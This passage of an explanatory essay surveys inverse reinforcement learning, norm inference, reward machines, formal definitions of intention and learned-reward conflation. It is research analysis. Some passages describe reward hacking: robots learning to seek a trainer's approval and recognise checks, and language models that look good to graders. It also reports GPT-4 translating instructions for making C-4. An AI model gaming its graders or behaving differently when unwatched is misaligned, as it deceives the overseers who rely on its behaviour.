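| s₀ | a₀, which leads to s₁ |
| s₁ | a₁, which leads to s₂, or a₂, which leads to s₀ |
| s₂ | a₀, which leads to s₁ |

Arnold and colleagues state two norms in terms of what is true in each state. In this small world, the first requires an agent that has been in s₀ to go to s₁ and then to s₂. The second requires an agent that has been in s₂ to go to s₁ and then somewhere other than s₂, which can only be s₀.

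An agent that starts in s₀ and obeys both norms takes a₀ to s₁, a₁ to s₂, a₀ back to s₁ and a₂ back to s₀, then repeats the cycle. The right action at s₁ alternates between a₁ and a₂, just as the person who should pay at the till alternates.

Every Markov reward function has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Its action at s₁ matches the obedient agent's on only half of the obedient agent's visits there, so Arnold and colleagues conclude that the policy fails half the time. But an agent that followed such a policy by itself would do worse at s₁. If it always took a₁, it would be right on the first visit, but after that it would always arrive from s₂ and be wrong. If it always took a₂, it would always arrive from s₀ and be wrong every time. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin is right on half of the visits, and no memoryless policy does better in the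 long run.

A reward function could make a₁ and a₂ equally good at s₁. Alternating would then be an optimal policy, but so would always taking a₁. The reward therefore cannot make following the norms better than breaking them.

### The robot that had to remember consent

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, moved the argument to a more realistic setting. A simulated robot looks after an ill person and should give care only if the person wants it. At each step the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends no signal, in which case their wishes stay the same. The robot's state records the person's current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, but not which signal came last.

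In each trial, a demonstrator that followed the consent rule produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and an agent that maximised this reward then acted for another 30 trajectories of the same length. In all 500 trials, the agent was wrong on 30 to 70 per cent of steps, about as often as a robot that ignored the person completely would be. It either gave care without consent or withheld care that the person wanted.

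Kasenberg and colleagues' simulation does not support their claim that the Markov property was to blame. The state includes the robot's previous action, which can serve as the missing memory. A robot could obey any signal it receives and otherwise repeat its last action. This policy depends only on the current state, yet it follows the consent rule from the first signal onwards. A reward of 1 for each action that matches the policy, and 0 for any other, would make it optimal.

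The IRL program could not find that reward because Kasenberg and colleagues gave it one feature per state, so it could only infer rewards that depend on the state and not on the action. In this simulation, the robot's action decides whether the next state records care, and the signals arrive at random. A reward that depends only on the state therefore favours the same action in every state, and the robot learns either always to give care or never to give it.

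The policy of repeating the last action is fragile, because the robot would repeat any mistake until the next signal, on average five steps later. Kasenberg and colleagues' argument would have worked if they had left the previous action out of the state. The three-state example is better evidence than the simulation because it does not have this flaw: s₁ contains no information about where the agent came from.

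### Inferring a rule instead of a reward

As an alternative, Kasenberg and colleagues propose norm inference, which looks for an explicit rule that explains the behaviour. They write rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The consent rule is

G( (consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)) ).

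G means "now and at every later step", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first half means that whenever the person gives consent, the robot provides care at each following step until the person withdraws consent. The second half is the reverse. The formula uses X because careGiven describes the previous step. Another operator, F, means "now or at some later step".

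"Until" in this logic also requires the second event to happen eventually, so the formula would be false for a person who consented and never withdrew consent, however good the care. This causes no problem in the simulation, because new signals keep arriving.

A program can translate any such formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states, or nodes, that moves between them as events occur. The automaton for the consent rule needs one node for "care wanted" and another for "care not wanted". The program then pairs each state of the world with each node. Each pair contains all the history relevant to the rule, so the Markov property holds again and the best action depends only on the current pair.

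Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, explain how to find the rule. They start by measuring how badly a sequence of events breaks a candidate formula φ. This violation cost is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete to make the rest obey φ:

Viol(φ) = min over N of Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t in N,

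where N is a set of deleted steps. Take the rule "the table is always clear", with γ = 0.9. If the table is dirty only at steps 2 and 3, the cost is 0.9² + 0.9³, or about 1.54. If it is never clear, the cost is 10, the maximum. A simple test of whether the rule holds would treat these two tables alike.

The program looks for rules that the demonstrator mostly keeps and a random agent mostly breaks. It subtracts the violation cost of random behaviour from that of the observed behaviour and favours formulas with a very negative result. Without this subtraction, a formula that is always true would do well because it has no violation cost, even though it explains nothing. The program also favours short formulas. It uses an evolutionary search that combines and mutates 100 formulas over 50 generations and keeps those that no other formula beats on both fit and length.

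In one test, the demonstrator tried at every step to reach a good state but succeeded only one time in a hundred. When the program scored formulas by the states the demonstrator reached, it favoured a formula that can never be true in 18 of 20 runs and found the right one, "always good", in only two. When it scored them by the demonstrator's actions, it found the right formula in all 20 runs. Like ordinary IRL, scoring by actions can identify what an agent is trying to achieve even when its attempts fail.

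The other test used a cleaning robot whose rule was, roughly, to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. In all 20 runs, the search failed to recover this rule and instead selected "the room is always clean", which is shorter and leads to the same behaviour. The inferred rule specifies an outcome rather than an action, and nothing in the demonstrations distinguished the two rules. Rules, like rewards, cannot always be identified from demonstrations. Kasenberg and Scheutz also concede that IRL could handle both tests and would probably be faster.

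The method's main practical weakness is that it is slow. Scoring by actions took about nine hours on average for the cleaning task, which had only 77 states and five actions. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Kasenberg and colleagues did not report running norm inference on the consent task, and they say finding the consent rule would take a long time. The consent simulation therefore shows that IRL fails, but leaves open whether norm inference would succeed.

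One test of norm inference used demonstrators that followed no norm at all. Each demonstrator moved around a 4 by 4 grid to collect as much reward as it could. The reward for each square was drawn at random, and the demonstrator had a 20 per cent chance of slipping in the wrong direction. The program inferred rules from 30 trajectories of 30 steps, and another agent then followed those rules. In many of the 50 trials, this agent earned almost as much reward as the demonstrator.

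Kasenberg and colleagues call their argument a "normative wager". If the demonstrator follows a norm, norm inference can represent that norm, and if not, it may still predict the behaviour well. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting an object's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The argument is a reasonable defence of norm inference as a way to predict behaviour, but the test also shows that norm inference does not distinguish norms from preferences, because the demonstrators had only preferences and the program represented those preferences as rules.

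### Putting the history into the state

One reply is that the designer left information out of the state. If the state also recorded which signal came last, the care robot's problem would be easy for IRL. In the lunch example, the state would record who paid last time.

Kasenberg and colleagues answer that a designer does not know in advance which parts of the past will matter, and that knowing this is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". The designer could keep everything, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not learn from experience. Even keeping only the signals from the last ten steps would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories, and 11 per cent of the time those steps would contain no signal. A program could instead learn which parts of the past to keep. They accept this solution but point out that norm inference already does it, since the automaton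 stores exactly the history that the rule needs. They also mention recurrent neural networks, which carry forward a summary of the past, but worry that people could not interpret what such a network had stored.

A designer can choose what to record without knowing the norm. For example, a designer can record the last signal without deciding whether the robot should obey it, or record who paid last without knowing that people take turns. Designers could also record types of event that matter to many norms, such as promises, requests and order of arrival. But a long list would make the reward harder to identify, and would still miss local customs.

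Norm inference also depends on a designer's choices, because the designer must supply statements such as "consentGiven" before the method can build a rule from them. Kasenberg and colleagues admit this but reply that IRL usually needs a similar list of features.

### What a Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) later studied which tasks a Markov reward, a reward without memory, can express. A designer might want an agent to follow any one of a set of acceptable policies, or might rank policies or sequences of events. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

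One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. A similar norm might require diners carrying trays to keep to one side, either left or right, along two aisles. Let V be the highest total reward a diner can get. If keeping left in both aisles and keeping right in both are optimal, each is worth V. Together, the two ways of switching sides contain the same four moves as these two policies, so their total is also 2V. Neither can be worth more than V, so each must be worth exactly V. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes switching sides optimal too. If the state recorded which side the diner took in the first aisle, the reward could make switching worse than staying on the same side.

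Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When they applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, some of the sets were inexpressible under almost all the conditions they tried. Expressible sets became rarer as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This matters for the method of observing people in different places, which assumes that one reward explains what they do everywhere.

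Despite these results, a Markov reward can still be useful for teaching norms. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that any policy that takes one fixed action in each state is the best policy under some Markov reward. Ranking all the other policies correctly is harder. Skalse and Abate consider this more important, because in complex environments a learner rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

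One ranking that matters for norms is strict priority, in which an agent first follows the norms as well as it can and considers its other goals only to break ties. Arnold and colleagues propose something close to this, an agent that would maximise reward only over the actions that best satisfy the norms. Skalse and Abate proved that, except in trivial cases, no single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking. A single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, in which a large enough gain in convenience can make up for a small breach of a norm. Whether this is a defect depends on the norm, since a weighted sum suits trade-offs such as that between politeness and speed.

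Skalse and Abate also study instructions about what could happen, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Many safety rules have this form. For example, diners should not block a fire exit with their bags, even when nobody needs to leave in a hurry. For any one dining hall, a designer could write an ordinary reward that penalises bags wherever they would block the exit, but would have to work out those places again if the floor plan changed. Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward can express such an instruction in every environment, unless the instruction does not actually depend on what is possible. This makes Arnold and colleagues' complaint about counterfactuals more precise, although it concerns what a reward can express rather than what an observer can infer from behaviour.

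### Rewards with a memory

A designer can also keep the reward function and have it track earlier events. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward based on its current node and the latest event. In the lunch example, it would have one node for each person's turn. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes how adding the machine's current node to what the agent observes makes the problem Markov again. The automaton in norm inference has the same benefit, so explicit rules are not the only way to handle history.

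Learning such a machine from a fixed set of recordings is harder than learning it by asking questions or experimenting, and *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that researchers have studied it less. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) extended IRL to this problem. Their program receives the agent's behaviour and labels for events, but not the rewards or the machine's nodes. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The program collects all such pairs of histories and searches for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes.

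Shehab and colleagues proved that if the world has |S| states and the true machine has at most u nodes, histories of length |S|u² are enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour. For a robot that patrols four rooms in order on a 4 by 4 grid, the formula gives 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but six were enough in practice.

The theorem does not guarantee that the program will find the true machine. In another example, a robot gets a reward of 1 at every step after stacking blocks in two arrangements in the right order. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement on the way, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. An agent that has done everything required can therefore look exactly like one that has irreversibly broken the rule, and more than 1,000 machines fitted the robot's behaviour.

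In a further paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) removed the need for labels. Their new program works out which places count as the same kind of event. This partly answers the objection that someone must supply the basic statements for norm inference. By choosing which histories to query, the program solved the patrol task in about an hour, while an exhaustive search took about two. The method still requires a small world with separate states and exact knowledge of how the agent would act after each queried history.

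### Tastes and norms can both need memory

Memory removes the obstacle in the three-state example, but the need for memory does not distinguish norms from preferences. Returning a tray is a norm that needs no memory, while a diner's dislike of having the same soup two days running is a preference that needs it, because what she wants today depends on what she ate yesterday.

Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent may need memory: it cannot observe something that matters now, or the task itself depends on what happened before. Taking turns to pay illustrates the second. The care robot illustrates the first, because the rule "give care if the person wants it" does not refer to the past. The robot has to remember the last signal only because it cannot see what the person wants now. It therefore has to remember one individual's preference, although respecting that preference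 may be a norm.

A reward machine could represent both the soup and the shared lunches, but the reward for paying in turn would still combine what the diner likes with the influence of the norm in one sum. Temporal logic does not separate preference from norm either. "If she has soup today, she does not have it tomorrow" and "if she pays today, she does not pay next time" have the same form, and neither shows whether anyone else demands the behaviour. An observer might learn more when the diner breaks the pattern. Nobody is likely to mind if she has soup again, but if she lets her aunt pay twice, someone may remind her that it was her turn.

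## Formal definitions of intention and what rewarding it would require

If the diner lets her aunt pay twice, how much the aunt minds may depend on why. The diner may have forgotten whose turn it was or hoped for a free lunch. The payment is the same either way, so a reward based on payments cannot reflect the difference.

A case with more at stake shows what different rewards depend on. A man in the food hall is holding a bowl of hot soup near a colleague. He has an 80 per cent chance of scalding the colleague if he throws it, and a 10 per cent chance of tripping and scalding the colleague if he carries it past. The table counts a scald as −10 and scores each case by what happened, by the average of what could have happened, and by what the man was trying to do.

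| | The soup hits the colleague | The soup misses |
|---|---|---|
| He means to scald his colleague and throws the soup | Result −10; expected result −8; aim −10 | Result 0; expected result −8; aim −10 |
| He means no harm and carries the soup past | Result −10; expected result −1; aim 0 | Result 0; expected result −1; aim 0 |

A reward based on results scores a bad throw the same as a safe walk, and an accident the same as an attack, when their results match. Averaging over the possible results removes the effect of luck, because each act then gets the same score however it turns out. A robot that threw soup repeatedly would average −8 per throw under either reward, so it would learn the same policy from both.

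Averaging over possible outcomes does not remove the effect of mistaken beliefs. Suppose a kitchen helper serves an allergic customer a sauce from a jar whose label wrongly says it contains no nuts. If the sauce makes allergic customers ill 90 per cent of the time, the helper's expected score is −9, although she was only trying to serve lunch. Someone who tries to poison the same customer with a sauce that turns out to contain no nuts has an expected score of 0.

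Calculating the average from each person's own beliefs would correct both scores, but it would also excuse carelessness. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give the example of a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them.

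An expected result calculated from the right beliefs still leaves out purpose. Suppose two men carry soup past the colleague, and both know that they have a 10 per cent chance of tripping. One is taking his lunch to a table, while the other hopes to trip, although he does nothing to make it more likely. The expected result is −1 for both men.

### Reading an aim and valuing it

IRL can read people's aims even when they fail, as with the diner who tripped on her way to the rack. Judging how good or bad the aim is requires something else, which a reward function of the form R(s, a) cannot provide. The two soup carriers are in the same state and take the same action, so R gives them the same number. A score that separated them would need more inputs, such as

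F(s, a, b, u, π),

where b is what the carrier believes, u is what he wants, and π is his policy, which includes what he would do in other circumstances.

A robot that already knew b could judge people by using IRL to estimate u and then applying F. Using F to train the robot itself would change the learning problem, because F depends on the robot's policy and an ordinary reward function does not.

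Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, built a model that reads aims, desires and norms together. After seeing an action A, an observer uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the agent's intention I, desires D and norms N. The updated probability of each combination is proportional to

P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I).

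For example, a man diverts a runaway trolley that would have killed one person onto a track where it kills two. If all three are strangers to him, observers tend to infer that he wanted to kill the two. If the one he saved is his brother, they tend to infer that he follows a norm of valuing loved ones more. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the judgements of 100 participants.

This shows that an observer can infer a norm from a single act, but only by using P(D, N), the observer's prior assumptions about which desires and norms are common. The model starts with a low probability that anyone wants to kill, so it favors another explanation. It also represents the norm as a change in desires, by counting a brother as 30 strangers, and it includes no community that demands this. It therefore relies on prior assumptions to separate desires from norms, as the program in the tray model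 did.

### Three definitions and one trolley

The trolley problem is a standard test for definitions of intention. A trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Suppose each death is worth −1 to her and the effort of pulling the lever −0.1. Pulling it is then worth −1.1 and doing nothing −5, so she pulls it. Does she intend the man's death?

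Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues represent her decision with an influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show how her choice affects events and how those events affect her utility, which she tries to maximize. They find her best plan and the result she can foresee, then look for the smallest sets of events whose removal from the diagram would change the plan. Without the five people in the diagram, she would leave the lever alone, so she intends to save them. She would still pull the lever if the man were removed, so his death is a side effect.

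Halpern holds outcomes fixed instead of removing them. Suppose the five were certain to survive whatever the bystander did. Leaving the lever alone would then be worth 0 and pulling it −1.1, so she would no longer have a reason to pull it. She therefore intends to affect whether they live. If the man were certain to die, leaving the lever alone would be worth −6, so she would still pull it.

This procedure identifies what the agent intends to affect, but not which result she wants. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend death even if the patient dies. Halpern therefore adds a second step, in which the agent intends the best result she believes her action could produce.

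Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on Halpern's first step and replace the second. An agent following policy π intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other policy π̂ at least as good for the agent. Writing E for expected utility and Y for the outcomes that are guaranteed, the condition is

E(π) ≤ E(π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π).

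For the survival of the five, this gives −1.1 ≤ 0, which is true. For the man's death it gives −1.1 ≤ −6, which is false.

Y must also be as small as possible, but it may contain several outcomes. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these would be enough on its own. If all three were guaranteed even without her giving, she would have no reason to give, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but adding this to Y makes no difference, so she does not intend it.

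Ward and colleagues apply the same requirement to circumstances. Suppose a recommendation program shows a user addictive videos so that she keeps watching. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program an even higher reward. By Halpern's second step, the program intends her to watch only when she falls asleep, because that is the best possible result, even though the program cannot cause it. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends her to watch only in the circumstances where its choice of video determines whether she watches.

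### Estimating intention from a policy

These definitions require the observer to know what the agent believes and wants. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, need only the agent's policy and an accurate Markov decision process for its surroundings. They choose an event, such as a collision, and calculate three probabilities: P_max under the policy most likely to cause it, P_min under the policy least likely to cause it, and P_π under the agent's own policy. From these they define

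agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Agency measures how much any policy could affect the event. The quotient measures how close the agent comes to doing everything it can to bring the event about. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues study a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. They count an intention quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that average agency is at least 0.5. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, because by then it could do little to avoid the pedestrian. They therefore varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution, and calculated what the same policy would do. With 21 scenarios, the quotient reached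 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, which they counted as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

A second car's final quotient was 0.14, which is evidence against intention. A third car's quotient stayed at about 0.53 even after 100 scenarios, so the result was inconclusive.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, explains that the quotient allows for imperfect pursuit of a goal because an agent may have stopped training too early, have several goals to balance, or have learned in a slightly different environment. An agent that acts at random may also sometimes look as if it has a goal, so he treats a high quotient only as evidence of intention and suggests checking for commitment as well. A committed agent keeps its quotient high from some point onwards, as long as the event remains possible but not certain.

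### Side effects and means

The quotient gives a different result for the trolley problem. The man is certain to die if the bystander pulls the lever and certain to live if she doesn't. Her quotient for killing him is therefore 1, the same as for saving the five, so the measure does not separate what she wanted from what she accepted.

More scenarios would help if the investigator chose them well. With nobody on the main track, a bystander who only wanted to save lives would leave the lever alone, so her quotient for killing the man would be 0. Her average over the two scenarios would be 0.5, which is inconclusive, whereas someone who wanted the man dead would score 1 in both. Changing the ice and the pedestrian's caution does not test a car's motive in this way. A car that drove fast to save time could also have a high quotient if driving fast reliably led to hitting people.

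The law does not always excuse side effects. Ward and colleagues test their definition against requirements that the researcher Hal Ashton drew up for judging algorithms. One requirement is that an agent can indirectly intend an almost certain side effect, as when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. Ward and colleagues leave out indirect intent because they define only direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car, but he does not intend to destroy it. A reward that penalized only intended harm would therefore give Bob no reason to spare the car.

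Halpern deals with this by separating blame from intention. In his definition, an agent's degree of blameworthiness depends on how much more likely its act makes a bad outcome than an alternative would, and it falls if the alternative would have burdened the agent heavily. Compared with leaving the bowl on the table, throwing the soup has a blameworthiness of 0.8 and carrying it 0.1, in proportion to the expected results in the first table. He gives praise for a good outcome only if the agent intended it.

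Outcomes that serve as means raise a different problem. In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. The three definitions based on removing or fixing outcomes now imply that the bystander intends the trolley to hit him, because pulling the lever would save nobody if it missed him. They still imply that she does not intend his death, because the trolley would stop even if he survived.

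That answer depends on treating the collision and the death as separate events. If the model has one variable for both, she intends his death. Halpern thinks this model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision, and he accepts that intention depends on the choice of model.

Whether an agent intends a result also depends on the alternatives in the model. Halpern describes a man who takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars and impresses his girlfriend. If his alternative was not to work, he intends both results. If his alternative was another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money anyway. A reward for good intentions would therefore depend on which alternatives the designer put in the model.

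### Treating means as ends

Even a correct list of what someone intends does not show which of those things she wants for their own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook more vegetables if she prefers their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she chose the vegetables for her health.

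Let r(s) be what a person wants from state s for its own sake, and V(s) its value, the total reward she can expect from that state onwards, measured relative to her long-run average. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. With a small β, the learned reward is almost entirely correct.

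Their example has a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. From the common state, the agent has a small chance ε of reaching the instrumental state at each step. It can then stay there or go on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state.

In the food hall, the common state could be the rest of the day, the instrumental state standing in the queue, and the goal eating soup. Suppose M is 1,000, ε is 0.01, and an assistant that decides when the diner moves has learned a reward with β = 0.02. Setting the value of the common state to 0 gives these numbers:

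| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queue | −1 | 979.4 | 18.6 |
| Soup | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.8 |

If the diner always moves on, she spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the queue and one eating soup. Her true reward averages 999/102, or about 9.8 per step. The learned reward averages about 10.0 per step for the same policy, but 18.6 for staying in the queue. An assistant that maximised the learned reward would therefore keep her in the queue forever, where her true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

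Marklund and colleagues proved that this can happen however slight the conflation is. For any minimum value of β, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1. Their proof uses M greater than 9/β² and ε less than β/3. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, since the soup example goes wrong without meeting them.

The mistake resembles potential shaping, but potential shaping is harmless because it adds the next state's bonus and subtracts the current state's, so an agent cannot keep collecting the bonus by staying in the same state. A conflated reward adds the bonus again at every step.

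Marklund and colleagues also show how a program could learn such a reward. In a common method, people choose between two short sequences of behaviour, and the program treats each choice as a comparison of only the rewards within the sequences. If people also consider where each sequence leads, the program counts expected future reward as present reward. When each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the program learns V plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this learned reward produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

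This second result assumes unlimited data and people who judge future rewards correctly. Both results about bad policies apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can rarely visit the most rewarding states but can easily stay in unrewarding states that lead to them. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a reward learned from people had to climb a ladder on the way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They have not shown how often such problems occur in practice, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation.

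Rewarding attempts carries the same risk, because an attempt is usually a means to something else. A robot rewarded at every step for trying to rack a tray could earn more by trying forever than by succeeding. An observer could find out whether the diner cares about the queue or the soup by bringing soup to her table and seeing whether she still queues.

### Testing a system whose beliefs are unknown

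Ward and colleagues also use guaranteed outcomes to define intention behaviourally, without needing to know the agent's beliefs. Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. The set of outcomes must again be as small as possible.

This test can separate the two diners who behaved identically but had different rewards. The first got −1 for walking to the rack and 3 for the racked tray, and the second got 0.8 and 1. If a cleaner promises to rack their trays, staying seated is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the first diner and 0.9 to the second. The first diner then stays at her table, which shows that she had been walking to get the tray racked, while the second still walks.

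Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When Ward and colleagues put the coin directly in front of this agent, it kept running to the right, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level once it had the coin. This is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

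The behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and wants if the agent makes the best choice after every possible change to its surroundings and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. These are strong assumptions about the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows why some such assumptions are needed. Without them, almost anything that adapts has intentions under the behavioural definition. For example, a thermostat turns off the heating when something else warms the room, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm.

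The test may not give a single answer for learned systems. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user had the knowledge.

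Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, the teaching may have been intentional. The two replies fit both explanations. Naming C-4 in the request without saying that the user knew how to make it would test whether the name alone caused the refusal.

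A reward based on such tests would have the same uncertainty. The system may have a definite intention that the tests don't reveal, or it may have learned a collection of responses that no single set of beliefs and wants describes.

### Rewarding the appearance of good intentions

If a trainer could usually tell good intentions from bad ones and rewarded a robot accordingly, the robot would have a reason to look well-intentioned. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, compare a donor who gives to a medical charity because people are dying with one who gives because it looks good. The donation may be right in both cases, but only the first donor responds to the situation in a fitting way. They also note that agents trained by reinforcement learning cannot justify their decisions beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward".

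Ward and colleagues' definition makes the problem more precise. Suppose a robot helps a customer and gets a reward when a trainer judges that it meant well. If the trainer's approval were guaranteed, the robot would have no reason to help, so it intends to win approval. It also intends to help, but only as a means, and would stop if it found an easier way to win approval. Similarly, the diner who returns her tray to avoid reproach leaves it when nobody is watching.

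Judgements of intention can still be useful in training. If the trainer can detect pretence and helping is easier for the robot than pretending, the reward will still train the robot to help. The trainer could also check what the robot does when it believes that nobody will judge it. But if the results affect the reward, the reward gives the robot an incentive to learn to recognise the check. Some language models have learned to look good to a grader without doing what the grader wanted.

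A designer can sometimes prevent a bad intention instead of trying to detect it. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its utility. A robot whose reward did not depend on the trainer's approval would have no reason to seek that approval. A trainer who rewards apparent good intentions creates this dependence, because the robot's behaviour affects the trainer's approval, which determines the reward.

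## Simulations that infer shared norms from many demonstrators

Judging one diner's intentions requires detailed knowledge of what she believes and wants. Inferring the hall's norms could be easier, because an observer can compare many diners with different tastes who are all subject to the same norms. Several programs therefore treat what varies between people as preference, and what holds for all of them as a norm or a constraint. People may reason in a similar way. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposes that people think of norms as limits on behaviour that everyone in a social setting shares.

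Assuming that all demonstrators share a norm isn't enough to separate it from their preferences. In the tray model, every diner had her own liking u and all of them felt the same pull n, so the observer always had one more unknown than equations. The programs therefore add assumptions about the form of preferences and norms. For instance, a preference might apply to every place of a certain kind, while a ban applies to particular places. If diners who love window seats fill every window table except one, day after day, their love of windows can't explain the empty table, but a ban on that table could.

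### Forbidden cells and different tastes

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to simulated walkers. Their program, MOCI, has to work out which cells of a grid are forbidden to everyone and which kinds of terrain each type of walker likes. They compare this to watching drivers who are all subject to the same speed limits, though some prefer short routes and others scenic ones.

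MOCI assumes that walkers choose their paths with some randomness but favour those with a high total reward. Let f(ξ) count the cells of each terrain on a path ξ, let w be a walker's weights for the terrains, and let C now stand for the set of forbidden cells. A path that avoids C has the probability

P(ξ | C, w) = e^(w · f(ξ)) / Z(C, w),

where Z adds up e^(w · f) over all the paths that avoid C. Any path through a forbidden cell has probability 0.

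The program knows how many types of walker there are, but not which type produced which path. If type k makes up a share qₖ of the walkers, the log-likelihood of all the observed paths is

L = Σᵢ ln( Σₖ qₖ P(ξᵢ | C, wₖ) ).

MOCI searches for the shares, weights and forbidden cells that make L large. It starts with random weights and no forbidden cells, then repeats a cycle.

MOCI first estimates which type of walker each path came from. If a path has a probability of 0.02 for walkers who like grass and 0.005 for walkers who like rocks, and the two types are equally common, MOCI assigns 80 per cent of the path to the walkers who like grass. It then updates its estimate of how common each type is and adjusts each type's weights. If the paths assigned to the walkers who like grass cross four grass cells on average and their current weights predict three, MOCI raises their weight on grass.

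Finally, MOCI chooses which cells to forbid from those that nobody entered. At each step, it forbids the cell whose removal raises L the most, and it stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. Forbidding such a cell raises L because it rules out paths that nobody took, which makes the observed paths more probable. With one type of walker, if the model predicted that a fraction p of paths would cross the cell, forbidding it raises the average log-likelihood per path by −ln(1 − p).

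Under this formula, MOCI can easily mistake a permitted cell for a forbidden one. With a threshold of 0.05, one of those that Shah and colleagues tested, it forbids any empty cell whose expected share of paths is at least 5 per cent. In a sample of only 20 paths, there is a 36 per cent chance that none crosses a permitted cell with an expected share of 5 per cent.

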